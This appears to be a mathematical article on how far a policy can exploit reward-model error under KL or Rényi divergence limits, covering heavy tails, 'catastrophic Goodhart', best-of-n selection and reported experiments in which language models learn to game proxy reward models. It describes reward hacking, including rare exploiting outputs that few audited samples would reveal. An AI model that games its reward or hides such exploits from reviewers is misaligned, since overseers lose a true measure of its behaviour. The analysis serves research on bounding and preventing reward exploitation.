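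Suppose we roll a fair die in batches of 10, discard every batch that averages less than 4.5, and report one roll at random from the first batch that passes. The reported roll follows the distribution in the middle column. Its mean is 4.66 and its divergence from the fair die is 0.243 nats, while the least possible divergence for that mean is about 0.242. The procedure is therefore nearly an optimal exploiting policy, even though it never computes an exponential or solves a constrained problem. With a reward model in place of the die, the same procedure would need the true error of each output. It would also be slow. With 10 rolls per batch, only one batch in 26 passes, and larger batches come closer to the tilted die but pass exponentially less often.

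The optimal exploiting policy therefore produces outputs in the proportions we would expect in a large sample from the reference policy that happened to have the same high average error.

The principle gets its name from statistical physics. The Tel Aviv notes describe the $n$ outputs as the states of $n$ particles and the sum as the total energy. Nearly all configurations with a given energy per particle have a distribution of states close to the tilted one. A physical system moves among the configurations with its energy, so its distribution of states is close to the tilted one most of the time.

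### One policy and many samples

The limit on exploited error uses the same function as the theorems about averages, but it applies to the mean error of one policy, whereas the theorems describe the probability of an event under the reference policy. The limit is exact and does not depend on a sample size, so it holds for a policy that produces a single output. Apart from Chernoff's bound, the theorems give only the exponent of that probability, and only in the limit of many samples.

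Two bounds hold for every $n$. If no policy within $K$ nats of the reference has a mean error of at least $a$, then the probability that the average error of $n$ reference outputs is at least $a$ is at most $e^{-nK}$, which is Chernoff's bound. Conversely, if this probability is $p_n$, then the policy $q_n$ that conditioning produces has a mean error of at least $a$ and a divergence of at most $\frac1n\log(1/p_n)$.

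This second inference can considerably overstate the required divergence. A single fair roll is above 4.5 with probability 1/3, so by this inference $\log3=1.10$ nats are enough for an average of 4.5. But the policy that uses those 1.10 nats produces only fives and sixes and averages 5.5. An average of 4.5 requires only 0.178 nats, and the inference gives a figure close to that only when applied to samples of several hundred rolls.

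For a single reference output, $e^{-K}$ is an upper bound on the probability of an error of $a$ or more, but it can be a poor estimate of that probability. For the die, $e^{-0.178}$ is 0.84, whereas the actual probability is 1/3. For the flaw that causes an error of 100, raising the mean to 50 takes 2.76 nats, so the bound is $e^{-2.76}$, or 6.3%. The actual probability of an error of 50 or more is only 0.1%.

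A more serious mistake is to treat a small probability under the reference policy as evidence about an optimized one. The average of a hundred fair die rolls is 4.5 or more with a probability of about 1.5 in a billion. But loading the die by 0.178 nats per roll can make an average near 4.5 typical. The small probability applies only to the fair die, and optimization changes the distribution. Similarly, a developer who checks 100 outputs of the reference policy and finds an average error near zero learns little about what training could do within the KL budget, because that result was almost certain.

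The limit on a policy's mean error also doesn't limit the average error in a particular batch of its outputs. The tilted die has a mean of 4.5, and about half of all batches of 100 rolls from it average more than that. So a trained policy may still be within its budget if a batch of its outputs has an average error slightly above $a(K)$. Chernoff's bound, applied with the trained policy in place of the reference, limits how far above $a(K)$ that average can plausibly be.

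## How fast can exploited error grow as the divergence grows?

For light-tailed errors, the exploitable error $a(K)$ grows approximately as the square root of the KL budget $K$ when the budget is small, with a coefficient that depends only on the variance. At large budgets, its growth depends on the upper tail of the error and can be anything from zero to linear. For heavy-tailed errors, any positive budget allows an unlimited mean error.

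### Small budgets

To see where the square root comes from, suppose a policy multiplies the probability of each output $y$ by $1+h(y)$, where $h$ is small and has mean zero under the reference policy. The policy's mean error is $\mathbb{E}_P[hX]$, and its KL divergence is about $\mathbb{E}_P[h^2]/2$. Halving $h$ halves the mean error but cuts the divergence to a quarter. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

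$$\mathbb{E}_P[hX]\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[h^2]}\;\approx\;\sigma\sqrt{2K},$$

with equality when $h$ is proportional to $X$. A hundredth of a small budget therefore permits a tenth of the error.

Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, derives the next term. He wanted to know how far a simulated quantity, such as the waiting time of the hundredth customer in a queue, could be from the truth if the simulation's input distribution was slightly wrong. His proof expands the two formulas for the tilted policy in powers of $\lambda$. Let $\kappa_3$ and $\kappa_4$ be the third and fourth derivatives of $\Lambda$ at zero, which are the third and fourth *cumulants* of the error. For a centred error, $\kappa_3$ is the mean of $X^3$, so it is positive if large overratings outweigh large underratings. The divergence and the mean error are

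$$K=\lambda\Lambda'(\lambda)-\Lambda(\lambda)=\frac{\sigma^2\lambda^2}{2}+\frac{\kappa_3\lambda^3}{3}+\cdots,\qquad a=\Lambda'(\lambda)=\sigma^2\lambda+\frac{\kappa_3\lambda^2}{2}+\cdots$$

Solving the first equation for the tilt gives

$$\lambda=\frac{\sqrt{2K}}{\sigma}-\frac{2\kappa_3K}{3\sigma^4}+\cdots,$$

and substituting this into the second gives

$$a(K)=\sigma\sqrt{2K}+\frac{\kappa_3}{3\sigma^2}K+O(K^{3/2}).$$

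A positive $\kappa_3$ changes the mean error in two opposite ways. A given $\lambda$ uses more KL, so the budget permits a smaller $\lambda$, which lowers the mean error by $2\kappa_3K/(3\sigma^2)$. But a given $\lambda$ also produces more error, which adds $\kappa_3K/\sigma^2$. The net effect is an increase of $\kappa_3K/(3\sigma^2)$.

Lam assumes that $\Lambda$ is finite on both sides of zero. For the upper limit alone, a light upper tail and finite variance and third moment are enough. He also notes that only the square-root term changes sign for the largest possible fall in the mean. With positive skewness, a policy can therefore raise the mean error further than it can lower it. For exponential error and 2 nats, the largest rise is 3.51 and the largest fall is 0.95.

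The table compares the expansion with exact values for exponential error with variance 1, and for the flaw that causes an error of 100 with probability 0.001.

| Error | KL budget (nats) | Square-root term | With skewness term | Exact rise in mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Exponential | 2 | 2 | 3.33 | 3.51 |
| Rare flaw | 0.001 | 0.141 | 0.175 | 0.172 |
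| Rare flaw | 0.01 | 0.447 | 0.780 | 0.716 |
| Rare flaw | 0.5 | 3.16 | 19.8 | 12.65 |

The skewness term is as large as the square-root term at $K=18\sigma^6/\kappa_3^2$. That is 4.5 nats for the exponential error but only 0.018 nats for the rare flaw, and near or beyond this point the expansion is unreliable. Adding more terms may not help. The next one is

$$\sigma\left(\frac{\kappa_4}{24\sigma^4}-\frac{\kappa_3^2}{18\sigma^6}\right)(2K)^{3/2}.$$

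For the die from the previous section, $\kappa_3$ is zero, and at 0.178 nats this term improves the estimate from 1.02 to the exact value, 1.00. For the rare flaw at half a nat, it changes the estimate from 19.8 to −24.

The square-root law holds for every light-tailed error with finite variance, but the range of budgets where it is accurate varies greatly from one error to another. A developer who knows only the variance can't tell whether a budget of 0.01 nats is small enough for the law to be accurate.

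### Large budgets and the tail of the error

For large budgets, conditioning gives a simple lower bound on $a(K)$. As shown earlier, a policy that produces only outputs from a set of probability $e^{-K}$, in their original proportions, has a divergence of exactly $K$ nats. If the set contains the outputs with the largest errors, then

$$a(K)\;\ge\;\text{the mean of } X \text{ over the worst fraction } e^{-K} \text{ of reference outputs}.$$

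The tilted policy does better than this because it keeps a smooth range of errors instead of cutting off at a threshold. For the Gaussian and exponential errors with variance 1, the difference is small compared with the error itself at large budgets:

| KL budget (nats) | Tail probability $e^{-K}$ | Gaussian: tail mean | Gaussian: $a(K)$ | Exponential: tail mean | Exponential: $a(K)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
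| 2 | 0.135 | 1.61 | 2 | 2 | 3.51 |
| 8 | $3.4\times10^{-4}$ | 3.66 | 4 | 8 | 10.44 |
| 50 | $1.9\times10^{-22}$ | 9.78 | 10 | 50 | 54.01 |

In finance, the mean over the worst fraction of outcomes is called the *expected shortfall*, or conditional value at risk, and the threshold where that fraction begins is the *value at risk*. The curve $a(K)$ is called the *entropic value at risk*, a term that appeared earlier with the exponential formula. Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, credits Amir Ahmadi-Javid with introducing it and relating it to expected shortfall. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) cites Ahmadi-Javid's 2012 paper for the result that the measure's infimum formula gives the largest mean within a KL budget. According to *Entropic Risk-Averse Generalized Momentum Methods* (2022), entropic value at risk is the tightest upper bound on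 both value at risk and expected shortfall that Chernoff's inequality can give.

Entropic value at risk is also a *coherent* risk measure, so it is *subadditive*, unlike value at risk. Suppose that a reward model's error is the sum of two parts, one from a preference for long answers and one from a preference for flattery. Then the exploitable error for the sum is at most the sum of the exploitable errors for the parts at the same budget, because the limits on both parts apply to every policy within the budget. A developer can therefore bound two known flaws separately and add the results.

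Breuer and Csiszár object to expected shortfall as a measure of how wrong a bank's model might be because its worst cases are conditioned distributions, some of which they consider too different from the best guess to result from estimating the same data badly. This objection is weaker for an optimized policy, since sampling outputs until one passes a threshold produces exactly such a conditioned distribution.

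### From tail probabilities to growth rates

Chernoff's bound for a single output gives $I(x)\le-\log P(X\ge x)$. If the two sides are asymptotically equal, we can read the growth of $a(K)$ directly from the tail probabilities. For an error with no upper limit, the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as $x$ grows if and only if $-\log P(X\ge x)$ is asymptotic to some convex function. If the ratio tends to 1, then $I$ is such a function, because $I$ is convex. The converse is harder to prove, but it holds roughly because $\Lambda$ is approximately the Legendre transform of $-\log P(X\ge x)$, and transforming a convex function twice returns the original.

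The condition fails for an error with large gaps between its possible values. Suppose $X$ takes only the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with $P(X\ge2^k)=e^{-4^k}$ for $k\ge1$. Just above 1,024, $-\log P(X\ge x)$ jumps to four times its value at 1,024, because the next possible error is 2,048. But a policy can have a mean just above 1,024 by mixing a few outputs with error 2,048 into many with error 1,024, so the rate function barely changes there.

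Now consider tails of the form $P(X\ge x)=e^{-x^\theta}$. The exponent $x^\theta$ is convex if $\theta\ge1$, and then

$$I(x)\sim x^\theta,\qquad a(K)\sim K^{1/\theta}.$$

A Gaussian tail has $\theta=2$ after rescaling, so the exploitable error grows as the square root of the KL budget, while an exponential tail has $\theta=1$ and gives linear growth. With $\theta=4$, a budget 16 times as large doubles the exploitable error.

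Exploited error grows at most linearly in $K$ when the error is light-tailed, meaning that $\Lambda(\lambda)$ is finite for some positive $\lambda$. For any such $\lambda$, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives $a(K) \le (K+\Lambda(\lambda))/\lambda$. Let $\lambda_{\max}$ be the supremum of these $\lambda$. As $K$ grows, $a(K)/K$ tends to $1/\lambda_{\max}$, or to zero if $\Lambda(\lambda)$ is finite for every positive $\lambda$.

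These growth rates depend on events too rare for anyone to observe in samples from the reference policy. At 10 nats, the relevant events have a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so testing can still find them. At 50 nats, the probability is about $2\times10^{-22}$, and seeing one such event would take around $5\times10^{21}$ samples. Any numerical value for $a(50)$ therefore relies on an assumption about the tail, unless it comes from a known maximum error. For example, a flaw with probability $10^{-15}$ would not show up in any feasible random sample, but a policy could produce it every time with a budget of 34.5 nats.

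### Heavy tails

Suppose that the error is at least 1 and that $P(X>x)=x^{-3}$. Its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75, so there is nothing alarming about either. Errors above a million have probability $10^{-18}$. Let a policy raise that probability to $10^{-4}$ and shrink all other outputs in proportion. Its KL divergence is

$$10^{-4}\log\frac{10^{-4}}{10^{-18}}+0.9999\,\log\frac{0.9999}{1-10^{-18}}\;\approx\;0.0032-0.0001\;=\;0.0031\ \text{nats}.$$

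One output in 10,000 now has an error above a million. These outputs alone contribute at least 100 to the mean error (about 150, in fact), and shrinking the others lowers it by less than 0.001. The variance formula $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ would give a rise of 0.07.

Raising the threshold reduces the divergence further. A policy that produces errors above a billion once in ten million outputs also adds at least 100 to the mean, with a divergence of only 0.0000045 nats.

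The same construction works for every heavy-tailed error. To add about $c$ to the mean, give probability $c/t$ to errors above some large $t$. The divergence is then at most about

$$\frac ct\,\log\frac{1}{P(X>t)}.$$

An error is heavy-tailed exactly when $-\log P(X>t)/t$ comes arbitrarily close to zero at arbitrarily large $t$. Choosing such a $t$ lets us make the divergence as small as we like for any $c$, so every positive budget permits an unlimited mean error.

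Kwa and colleagues prove this as their Theorem 1, for a slightly narrower definition of heavy tails. In Theorem 2, they prove that with light tails, the rise in the mean goes to zero as the divergence does. They also extend the heavy-tailed result to language models. Appending a token to a text is deterministic and the reward depends only on the finished text, so a policy that chooses tokens can produce the required distribution over texts.

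Kwa and colleagues call the combined result *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the true reward is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and vanishing KL divergence from the reference policy, but their true reward ends up no higher than the reference policy's. The paper doesn't claim that training will find these policies. When training penalizes the divergence, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that divergence and reward both keep growing.

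They also point out that the error of a language model with a limited text length can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, since it has a largest value. If the error in the example is capped at one million, every theorem about light-tailed errors applies, but 0.0031 nats still add 100 to the mean. The square-root law holds only at extremely small budgets. Even at a billionth of a nat, it gives an increase of about 0.00004, when at least 0.000055 is possible. So whether a KL limit is useful depends on how large the cap is.

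Such a policy would also be hard to notice. Someone who read 1,000 of its outputs would have a 90% chance of seeing none of the bad ones.

### Limiting Rényi divergence instead

KL divergence misses this policy because it averages the *logarithm* of the factor by which outputs became more likely. The bad outputs became $10^{14}$ times as likely, but the logarithm of that is only 32, and they occur once in 10,000 outputs. *Rényi divergence* averages a power of the factor instead. For an order $\alpha>1$ it is

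$$D_\alpha(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\Big(\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\Big)^{\alpha-1}\right].$$

The Rényi divergence $D_\alpha$ never decreases as $\alpha$ grows, and it approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1. For the policy above, $D_2$ is about $\log(10^{-4}\times10^{14})=23$ nats, while the KL divergence is 0.0031 nats.

With $\alpha=2$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the rise in mean error for any error with finite variance:

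$$\mathbb{E}_Q[X]-\mathbb{E}_P[X]\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{e^{D_2(Q\|P)}-1}.$$

Dupuis and colleagues mention an equivalent inequality in their 2015 paper and describe it as weaker than the KL bound. They have good reason to prefer the KL bound for light tails, but for heavy tails it is infinite, while the $D_2$ bound is still finite. In the example, a limit of 0.0031 nats on $D_2$ keeps the rise below 0.05.

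The order $\alpha$ must be large enough for the reference distribution's tail. If we give errors above $t$ probability $c/t$ in the example, they contribute about $c^\alpha t^{2\alpha-3}$ to the average inside the logarithm. This contribution vanishes as $t$ grows if $\alpha$ is below 1.5, so a limit on $D_\alpha$ fails just as a KL limit does. A limit with $\alpha$ above 1.5 works. In general, the reference distribution must have a finite moment of order $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$.

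Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, assume that moment condition when they derive the optimal policy under a Rényi limit. Unless the budget is large enough for the policy to produce only outputs with the maximum reward, the optimum reweights each output by

$$\big(\text{reward}-t\big)_+^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where the subscript means that negative values count as zero, and $t$ is a threshold that makes the policy use the whole budget. With $\alpha=2$ the weight rises linearly with reward, whereas under a KL limit it rises exponentially. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation with restraining extreme rewards. But the truncation removes outputs *below* the threshold, so the restraint at the top must come from the slower growth of the weights.

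Their main guarantee is for *sub-Weibull* rewards, whose tail probabilities are at most $2e^{-(x/C)^\theta}$ for some scale $C$ (up to conventions about constants). If $\theta$ is below 1, these rewards can be heavy-tailed. The guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{reward}]-\mathbb{E}_P[\text{reward}]\;\le\;C\Big(2^{1/\theta}\big[D_\alpha(Q\,\|\,P)+C_{\alpha,\theta}\big]^{1/\theta}+2\Big),$$

where $C_{\alpha,\theta}$ depends only on $\alpha$ and $\theta$. The right side is more than $2C$ even when the policy hasn't changed at all, so the bound is of little use for small budgets. But it has the right rate of growth. Conditioning on an event of probability $e^{-K}$ has a Rényi divergence of exactly $K$ at every order, and for a tail like $e^{-x^\theta}$ it already gives a mean of order $K^{1/\theta}$. A Rényi limit thus extends the growth law for light tails to values of $\theta$ below 1.

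They also give an example of how KL fails for these tails. They draw $n$ independent values with $P(X\ge x)=e^{-x^\theta}$ and $\theta<1$, then select the largest with probability $c/\log n$ and otherwise select one at random. As $n$ grows, the KL divergence that measures how much the selection depends on the values approaches $c$ nats, but the mean of the selected value grows without limit, at least as fast as $(\log n)^{1/\theta-1}$.

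### Training with a Rényi penalty

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on small language models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on dialogues, then trained it against a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy reward model using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. A stronger 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, not used in training, stood in for the true reward. They used a penalty coefficient of $\beta=1$ and every whole-number order from 1 (KL) to 10. Each run lasted up to 1,500 steps, and they evaluated the model on 128 held-out prompts every 10 steps.

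They created heavy tails by raising the absolute value of each reward to a power $\kappa$ of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign, without claiming that the original proxy was heavy-tailed. This preserves the ranking of the responses, but a reward of 2 becomes 256 when $\kappa=8$. If the original rewards have sub-Gaussian tails, the new ones are sub-Weibull with $\theta=2/\kappa$, so $\theta$ ranged from 0.33 down to 0.2.

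With the KL penalty and the transformed rewards, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, but the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With orders from 2 to 10, that score typically rose and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they made the rewards heavy-tailed by adding random noise instead. They report these results mainly as curves and don't estimate the benefit numerically.

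In a second experiment, the heavy tails came from an attack on the reward model. Qwen3-1.7B learned to produce token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored highly, even if they were nonsense as text. The training used 5,000 prompts with eight responses each, and the reward model received only the response tokens. A separate reward model scored the decoded text as a check. Under KL, the attacked reward model's scores had a heavier upper tail. The separate model's score rose and then fell while the attacked model's score kept rising. With orders 2 and 4, both scores tended to rise together and then level off.

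These results agree with the theory, but the added stability may come partly from a stronger penalty rather than from the different treatment of rare outputs. Higher-order Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence, so with the same $\beta$ it penalizes any given policy at least as much. A comparison with KL at larger values of $\beta$ would help separate the two explanations, but both experiments used $\beta = 1$. The "true" reward in both was also a learned model with its own errors.

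### A straight line that no policy reaches

Between light tails with a well-behaved tilted policy at every budget and heavy tails with no limit at all, there is a borderline case. Let the error have a density proportional to

$$\frac{e^{-x}}{(1+x)^4},\qquad x\ge0.$$

We leave it uncentred, so its mean under the reference policy is 0.275. The mean of $e^{\lambda X}$ is finite up to and including $\lambda=1$, and infinite beyond. At $\lambda=1$ the exponentials cancel, and the tilted policy $P_1$ has density $3/(1+x)^4$. A direct calculation gives

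$$\Lambda(1)=0.354,\qquad\Lambda'(1)=0.5,\qquad\mathrm{KL}(P_1\,\|\,P)=0.5-0.354=0.146.$$

So the tilted policies stop at a mean error of 0.5 and a divergence of 0.146 nats. For a larger budget, the smallest Donsker–Varadhan bound is the one at the endpoint $\lambda=1$:

$$a(K)=K+0.354\qquad\text{for }K\ge0.146.$$

Beyond 0.146 nats the curve is a straight line, and no policy reaches it. By the shortfall formula from the proof of the tradeoff, a policy $Q$ within the budget misses the limit by

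$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_1)+\big(K-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\big).$$

For this to be zero, $Q$ would have to be $P_1$ and also use the whole budget, but $P_1$ uses only 0.146 nats.

Policies can still come arbitrarily close to the limit because $P_1$ is heavy-tailed. Its probability of an error above $t$ is $(1+t)^{-3}$, so moving a tiny amount of probability far into the tail raises the mean error with almost no divergence from $P_1$. Each extra unit of mean error adds about one nat of divergence from the reference policy. With a budget of 1 nat, the limit on mean error is 1.354. A policy that behaves like $P_1$, except that about one output in 1,800 has an error above 1,000, reaches 1.347.

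The nearly optimal policies are therefore all close to $P_1$, even though $P_1$ has a mean error of only 0.5. *Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models* (Csiszár and Breuer, 2015) proves more generally that almost-worst distributions cluster around a particular function. This function is the worst-case density if one exists, but otherwise it may not be a probability density.

This is a counterexample to the second part of Theorem 2 in Gourgoulias and colleagues, the claim that only an error with an upper bound can lack an optimal tilted policy. The mistake is in the proof of Lemma 22 in their appendix, where they assert without argument that both $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda'$ go to infinity as $\lambda$ approaches a finite $\lambda_{\max}$. In this example, $\Lambda$ approaches 0.354 and $\Lambda'$ approaches 0.5.

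The missing condition is *steepness*:

$$\Lambda'(\lambda)\to\infty\quad\text{as }\lambda\to\lambda_{\max},\ \text{whenever }\lambda_{\max}\text{ is finite}.$$

A tilted policy can attain the limit at every budget even when $\Lambda$ stays finite. For example, if the power in the density is 2 instead of 4, $\Lambda(1)$ is finite but $\Lambda'$ goes to infinity. The error fails to be steep only for powers above 2. Dupuis and colleagues (2015) leave a similar gap in a proof, where they claim that the divergence of the tilted distribution takes every positive value.

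Breuer and Csiszár had already treated such "pathological cases" in 2013, and noted that Ahmadi-Javid's work on the same problem did not address them.

The failure of steepness matters for training with a KL penalty. With $\beta$ slightly above 1, an optimizer of this error stops just short of 0.146 nats. With $\beta$ slightly below 1, the objective has no maximum, and the optimizer can keep increasing it by increasing the divergence. For exponential error, the maximum also disappears at $\beta=1$, but the optimal divergence grows without limit as $\beta$ falls toward 1, which could warn a developer. For this error, the optimal divergence stays below 0.146 nats as $\beta$ falls toward 1, and no penalty coefficient selects a budget of, say, 1 nat.

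## How close does picking the best of n samples come to the limit?

*Best-of-n* selection optimizes a score without training by drawing $n$ outputs independently from the reference policy and keeping the one that scores highest. The distribution of the kept output is itself a policy, so we can compare its mean error with the limit $a(K)$ at the same KL divergence. According to Yang and colleagues, best-of-n often gets more reward for a given divergence than reinforcement learning methods built to optimize that tradeoff.

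In practice the score is the proxy reward. Here we take the worst case, in which the score is the error $X$ itself.

### The divergence of best-of-n

Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a reference output has an error of at most $x$, and suppose that two draws never tie. An output with error $x$ wins if the other $n-1$ draws all have smaller errors, which has probability $F(x)^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ draws could be the winner, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of that output by $nF(x)^{n-1}$. Under the reference policy $u=F(X)$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and under best-of-n it has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is therefore

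$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n+(n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log u\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

because the last integral equals $-1/n$. The distribution of the error has dropped out. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84 nats and best-of-1,000 has 5.91, whatever the score measures.

For large $n$, the KL divergence is about $\log n-1$, so reaching $K$ nats takes about $e^{K+1}$ samples. Ziegler and colleagues used KL targets of 6 and 10 nats in training. Reaching these by picking the best of $n$ would take about 1,100 and 60,000 samples per prompt.

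Mroueh notes that several experimental papers used the formula as if it were always exact, but it's only an upper bound when scores can tie. He credits this bound to a 2024 paper by Beirami and colleagues, which covers finitely many outputs with distinct rewards, and he extends it to rewards that give several outputs the same score. His proof generates each score by applying a non-decreasing function to a continuous random number, so the largest number produces the winning score. The divergence of the largest number's distribution from that of a single number is exactly $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Applying the same function to both numbers can't increase the divergence, and merging different numbers into one score reduces it.

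In the extreme case where the reference policy always gives the same answer, best-of-n changes nothing, so its KL divergence from the reference is zero for every $n$.

Ties can make best-of-n look further from the limit than it is, because the formula log n − (n − 1)/n then overstates its divergence. Suppose the flaw causes an error of 100 with probability 0.001, and there is no error otherwise. If we break ties at random, best-of-1,000 returns a flawed output whenever it draws at least one, which happens with probability 63.2%. This multiplies the probability of every flawed output by one factor and the probability of every other output by a smaller one, so the result is a tilted policy. Its divergence is 3.71 nats, and its mean error of 63.2 is the largest possible at that divergence. The formula instead gives 5.91 nats, where the limit is 90.2.

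### Gaussian and exponential error

For continuous errors the formula is exact and the comparison is fair. Both errors in the table have mean 0 and variance 1.

| $n$ | KL (nats) | Gaussian: best-of-n | Gaussian: limit | Exponential: best-of-n | Exponential: limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.59 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 2.38 | 3.29 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 6.49 | 8.12 |
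| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 4.86 | 5.06 | 13.39 | 15.63 |

With Gaussian error, best-of-16 gets 92% of the limit and best-of-1,000 gets 94%. With exponential error the shares are 72% and 80%.

For best-of-$n$, Mroueh's sub-Gaussian limit is $\sigma\sqrt{2(\log n-(n-1)/n)}$, which equals the limit in the table when the error is Gaussian. The textbook bound on the largest of $n$ sub-Gaussian variables, $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, is looser and gives $2.35\sigma$ for $n=16$.

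In the exponential case we can work out the gap. The mean of the largest of $n$ exponential variables is $1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac1n$, which is about $\log n+0.577$, and centring subtracts 1. The limit satisfies $a=K+\log(1+a)$, with $K\approx\log n-1$. Subtracting the two gives

$$a(K)-\text{mean error of best-of-n}\;\approx\;\log\big(1+a(K)\big)-0.577.$$

Since $a(K)$ grows like $\log n$, the gap grows like $\log\log n$. It is 1.63 at a thousand samples and 2.23 at a million, and it reaches 3 only at about $10^{14}$. The mean error and the limit both grow much faster than the gap, so their ratio tends to one. With Gaussian error, the gap shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, though it is about 0.2 at both a thousand and a million samples.

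The exponential case is worse because best-of-n can't make any output more than $n$ times as likely. The factor $nF(x)^{n-1}$ levels off at $n$, while the tilted policy's factor keeps growing exponentially with the error. For exponential error and a KL budget of 5.91 nats, the tilted policy makes an output with error 19 about six million times as likely, while best-of-1,000 makes it at most a thousand times as likely.

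The same cap protects against heavy-tailed errors. The KL limit is then infinite, but the mean error of best-of-n is at most $n$ times the mean of the positive part of $X$. For tails like $e^{-x^\theta}$, Zhang and colleagues show that this mean error grows no faster than a multiple of $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$.

If the errors are bounded, Mroueh has another limit that holds even when the score isn't the error. It uses the *total variation distance*, the largest change in the probability of any event, which for best-of-n is at most

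$$n^{-1/(n-1)}-n^{-n/(n-1)}.$$

If no error is larger than $\varepsilon$ in either direction, the exploited error is at most $2\varepsilon$ times the total variation distance between the best-of-$n$ and original distributions. This bound is $0.5\varepsilon$ for $n=2$ and $1.56\varepsilon$ for $n=16$. Using Pinsker's inequality to bound the distance by the KL divergence gives looser bounds of $0.62\varepsilon$ and $1.92\varepsilon$.

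### Errors for which best-of-n is optimal

Best-of-n reaches the limit when its factor $nF(x)^{n-1}$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda x}$ for some $\lambda$. This requires $\log F$ to be a straight line:

$$F(x)=e^{(x-b)/s}\quad\text{for }x\le b.$$

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, for continuous scores, the two policies agree exactly only when the error is the reversed exponential mentioned earlier, with its ceiling at $b$. With mean 0 and variance 1, best-of-n has a mean error of $1-1/n$, which equals $a(K)$ for every $n$.

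They also check a discrete version with $d$ equally likely outputs, whose scores are the logarithms of $1/d, 2/d,\dots,1$, up to scale and shift. For fixed $n\ge4$ and large $d$, the divergence of best-of-n from the tilted policy is about

$$\frac{n}{8(n-2)\,d^2}.$$

Best-of-n is also nearly optimal for other errors whose distributions have a maximum and behave similarly near it. If $X$ is uniform on an interval, best-of-n uses at most about 0.023 nats more KL than the minimum needed for the same mean error, and best-of-16 uses only 0.002 nats more.

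Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, improve on this by making the number of samples random. Their *Best-of-Poisson* method draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. Because $\mu$ can be any positive number, the method can reach KL divergences between those that best-of-n gives for fixed whole numbers of samples. For uniform scores, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilted policy with the same mean score.

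They argue that assuming uniform scores loses little generality, since replacing any continuous score with its rank makes it uniform. This doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only ranks, but it changes the tilted policy, which depends on the size of each error. Best-of-Poisson can't make an output more than $\mu+1$ times as likely, so with exponential error it has the same weakness as best-of-n.

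A different fix is to choose among the $n$ draws at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda X}$. As $n$ grows with $\lambda$ fixed, the result approaches the tilted policy for any bounded error. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that for scores between 0 and 1, the mean score falls short of the tilted policy's by a fraction of at most

$$\frac{M}{M+n},$$

where $M+1$ is the factor by which the tilted policy multiplies the probability of an output with score 1. For the rare flaw, rescaled to an error of 1, a tilt that raises its probability from 0.1% to 50% has $M=499$. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 1%, we would need about 49,400 samples.

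### Long outputs and Sanov's theorem

Yang and colleagues study best-of-n when outputs are long and the number of samples grows with their length. They assume that the reference policy is *memoryless*, meaning that it draws $m$ tokens independently from one distribution $p$, and that the reward is the sum of per-token rewards. Best-of-n gets $n=e^{m\delta}$ samples, and the KL-constrained policy gets a budget of $\log n=m\delta$ nats, or $\delta$ per token.

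We can state their result for errors by letting the total error be a sum over tokens. The weight $e^{\lambda X}$ is then a product with one factor per token, so the optimal policy also draws its tokens independently, each from the tilted version of $p$ that is $\delta$ nats from $p$. Its mean error per token is $a(\delta)$.

Sanov's theorem shows why best-of-n ends up in the same place. The probability that a reference output has token frequencies close to $\nu$ is roughly $e^{-m\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|p)}$. Among $e^{m\delta}$ draws, the expected number with those frequencies is therefore about

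$$e^{m(\delta-\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|p))}.$$

This number goes to zero when $\nu$ is farther than $\delta$ from $p$, so we almost certainly see no such output, but it grows exponentially when $\nu$ is closer. The draws therefore contain nearly every set of token frequencies within $\delta$ nats of $p$ and almost none beyond. Best-of-n picks the output with the highest mean error, which amounts to solving the budget problem for a single token. So the chosen output's token frequencies converge to the tilted distribution, and its error per token converges to $a(\delta)$.

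The shortfall formula bounds the divergence of best-of-n from the tilted policy by $\lambda$ times the shortfall in best-of-n's total error. For any $\varepsilon>0$, this shortfall is less than $\varepsilon m$ when $m$ is large enough, so the divergence per token goes to zero.

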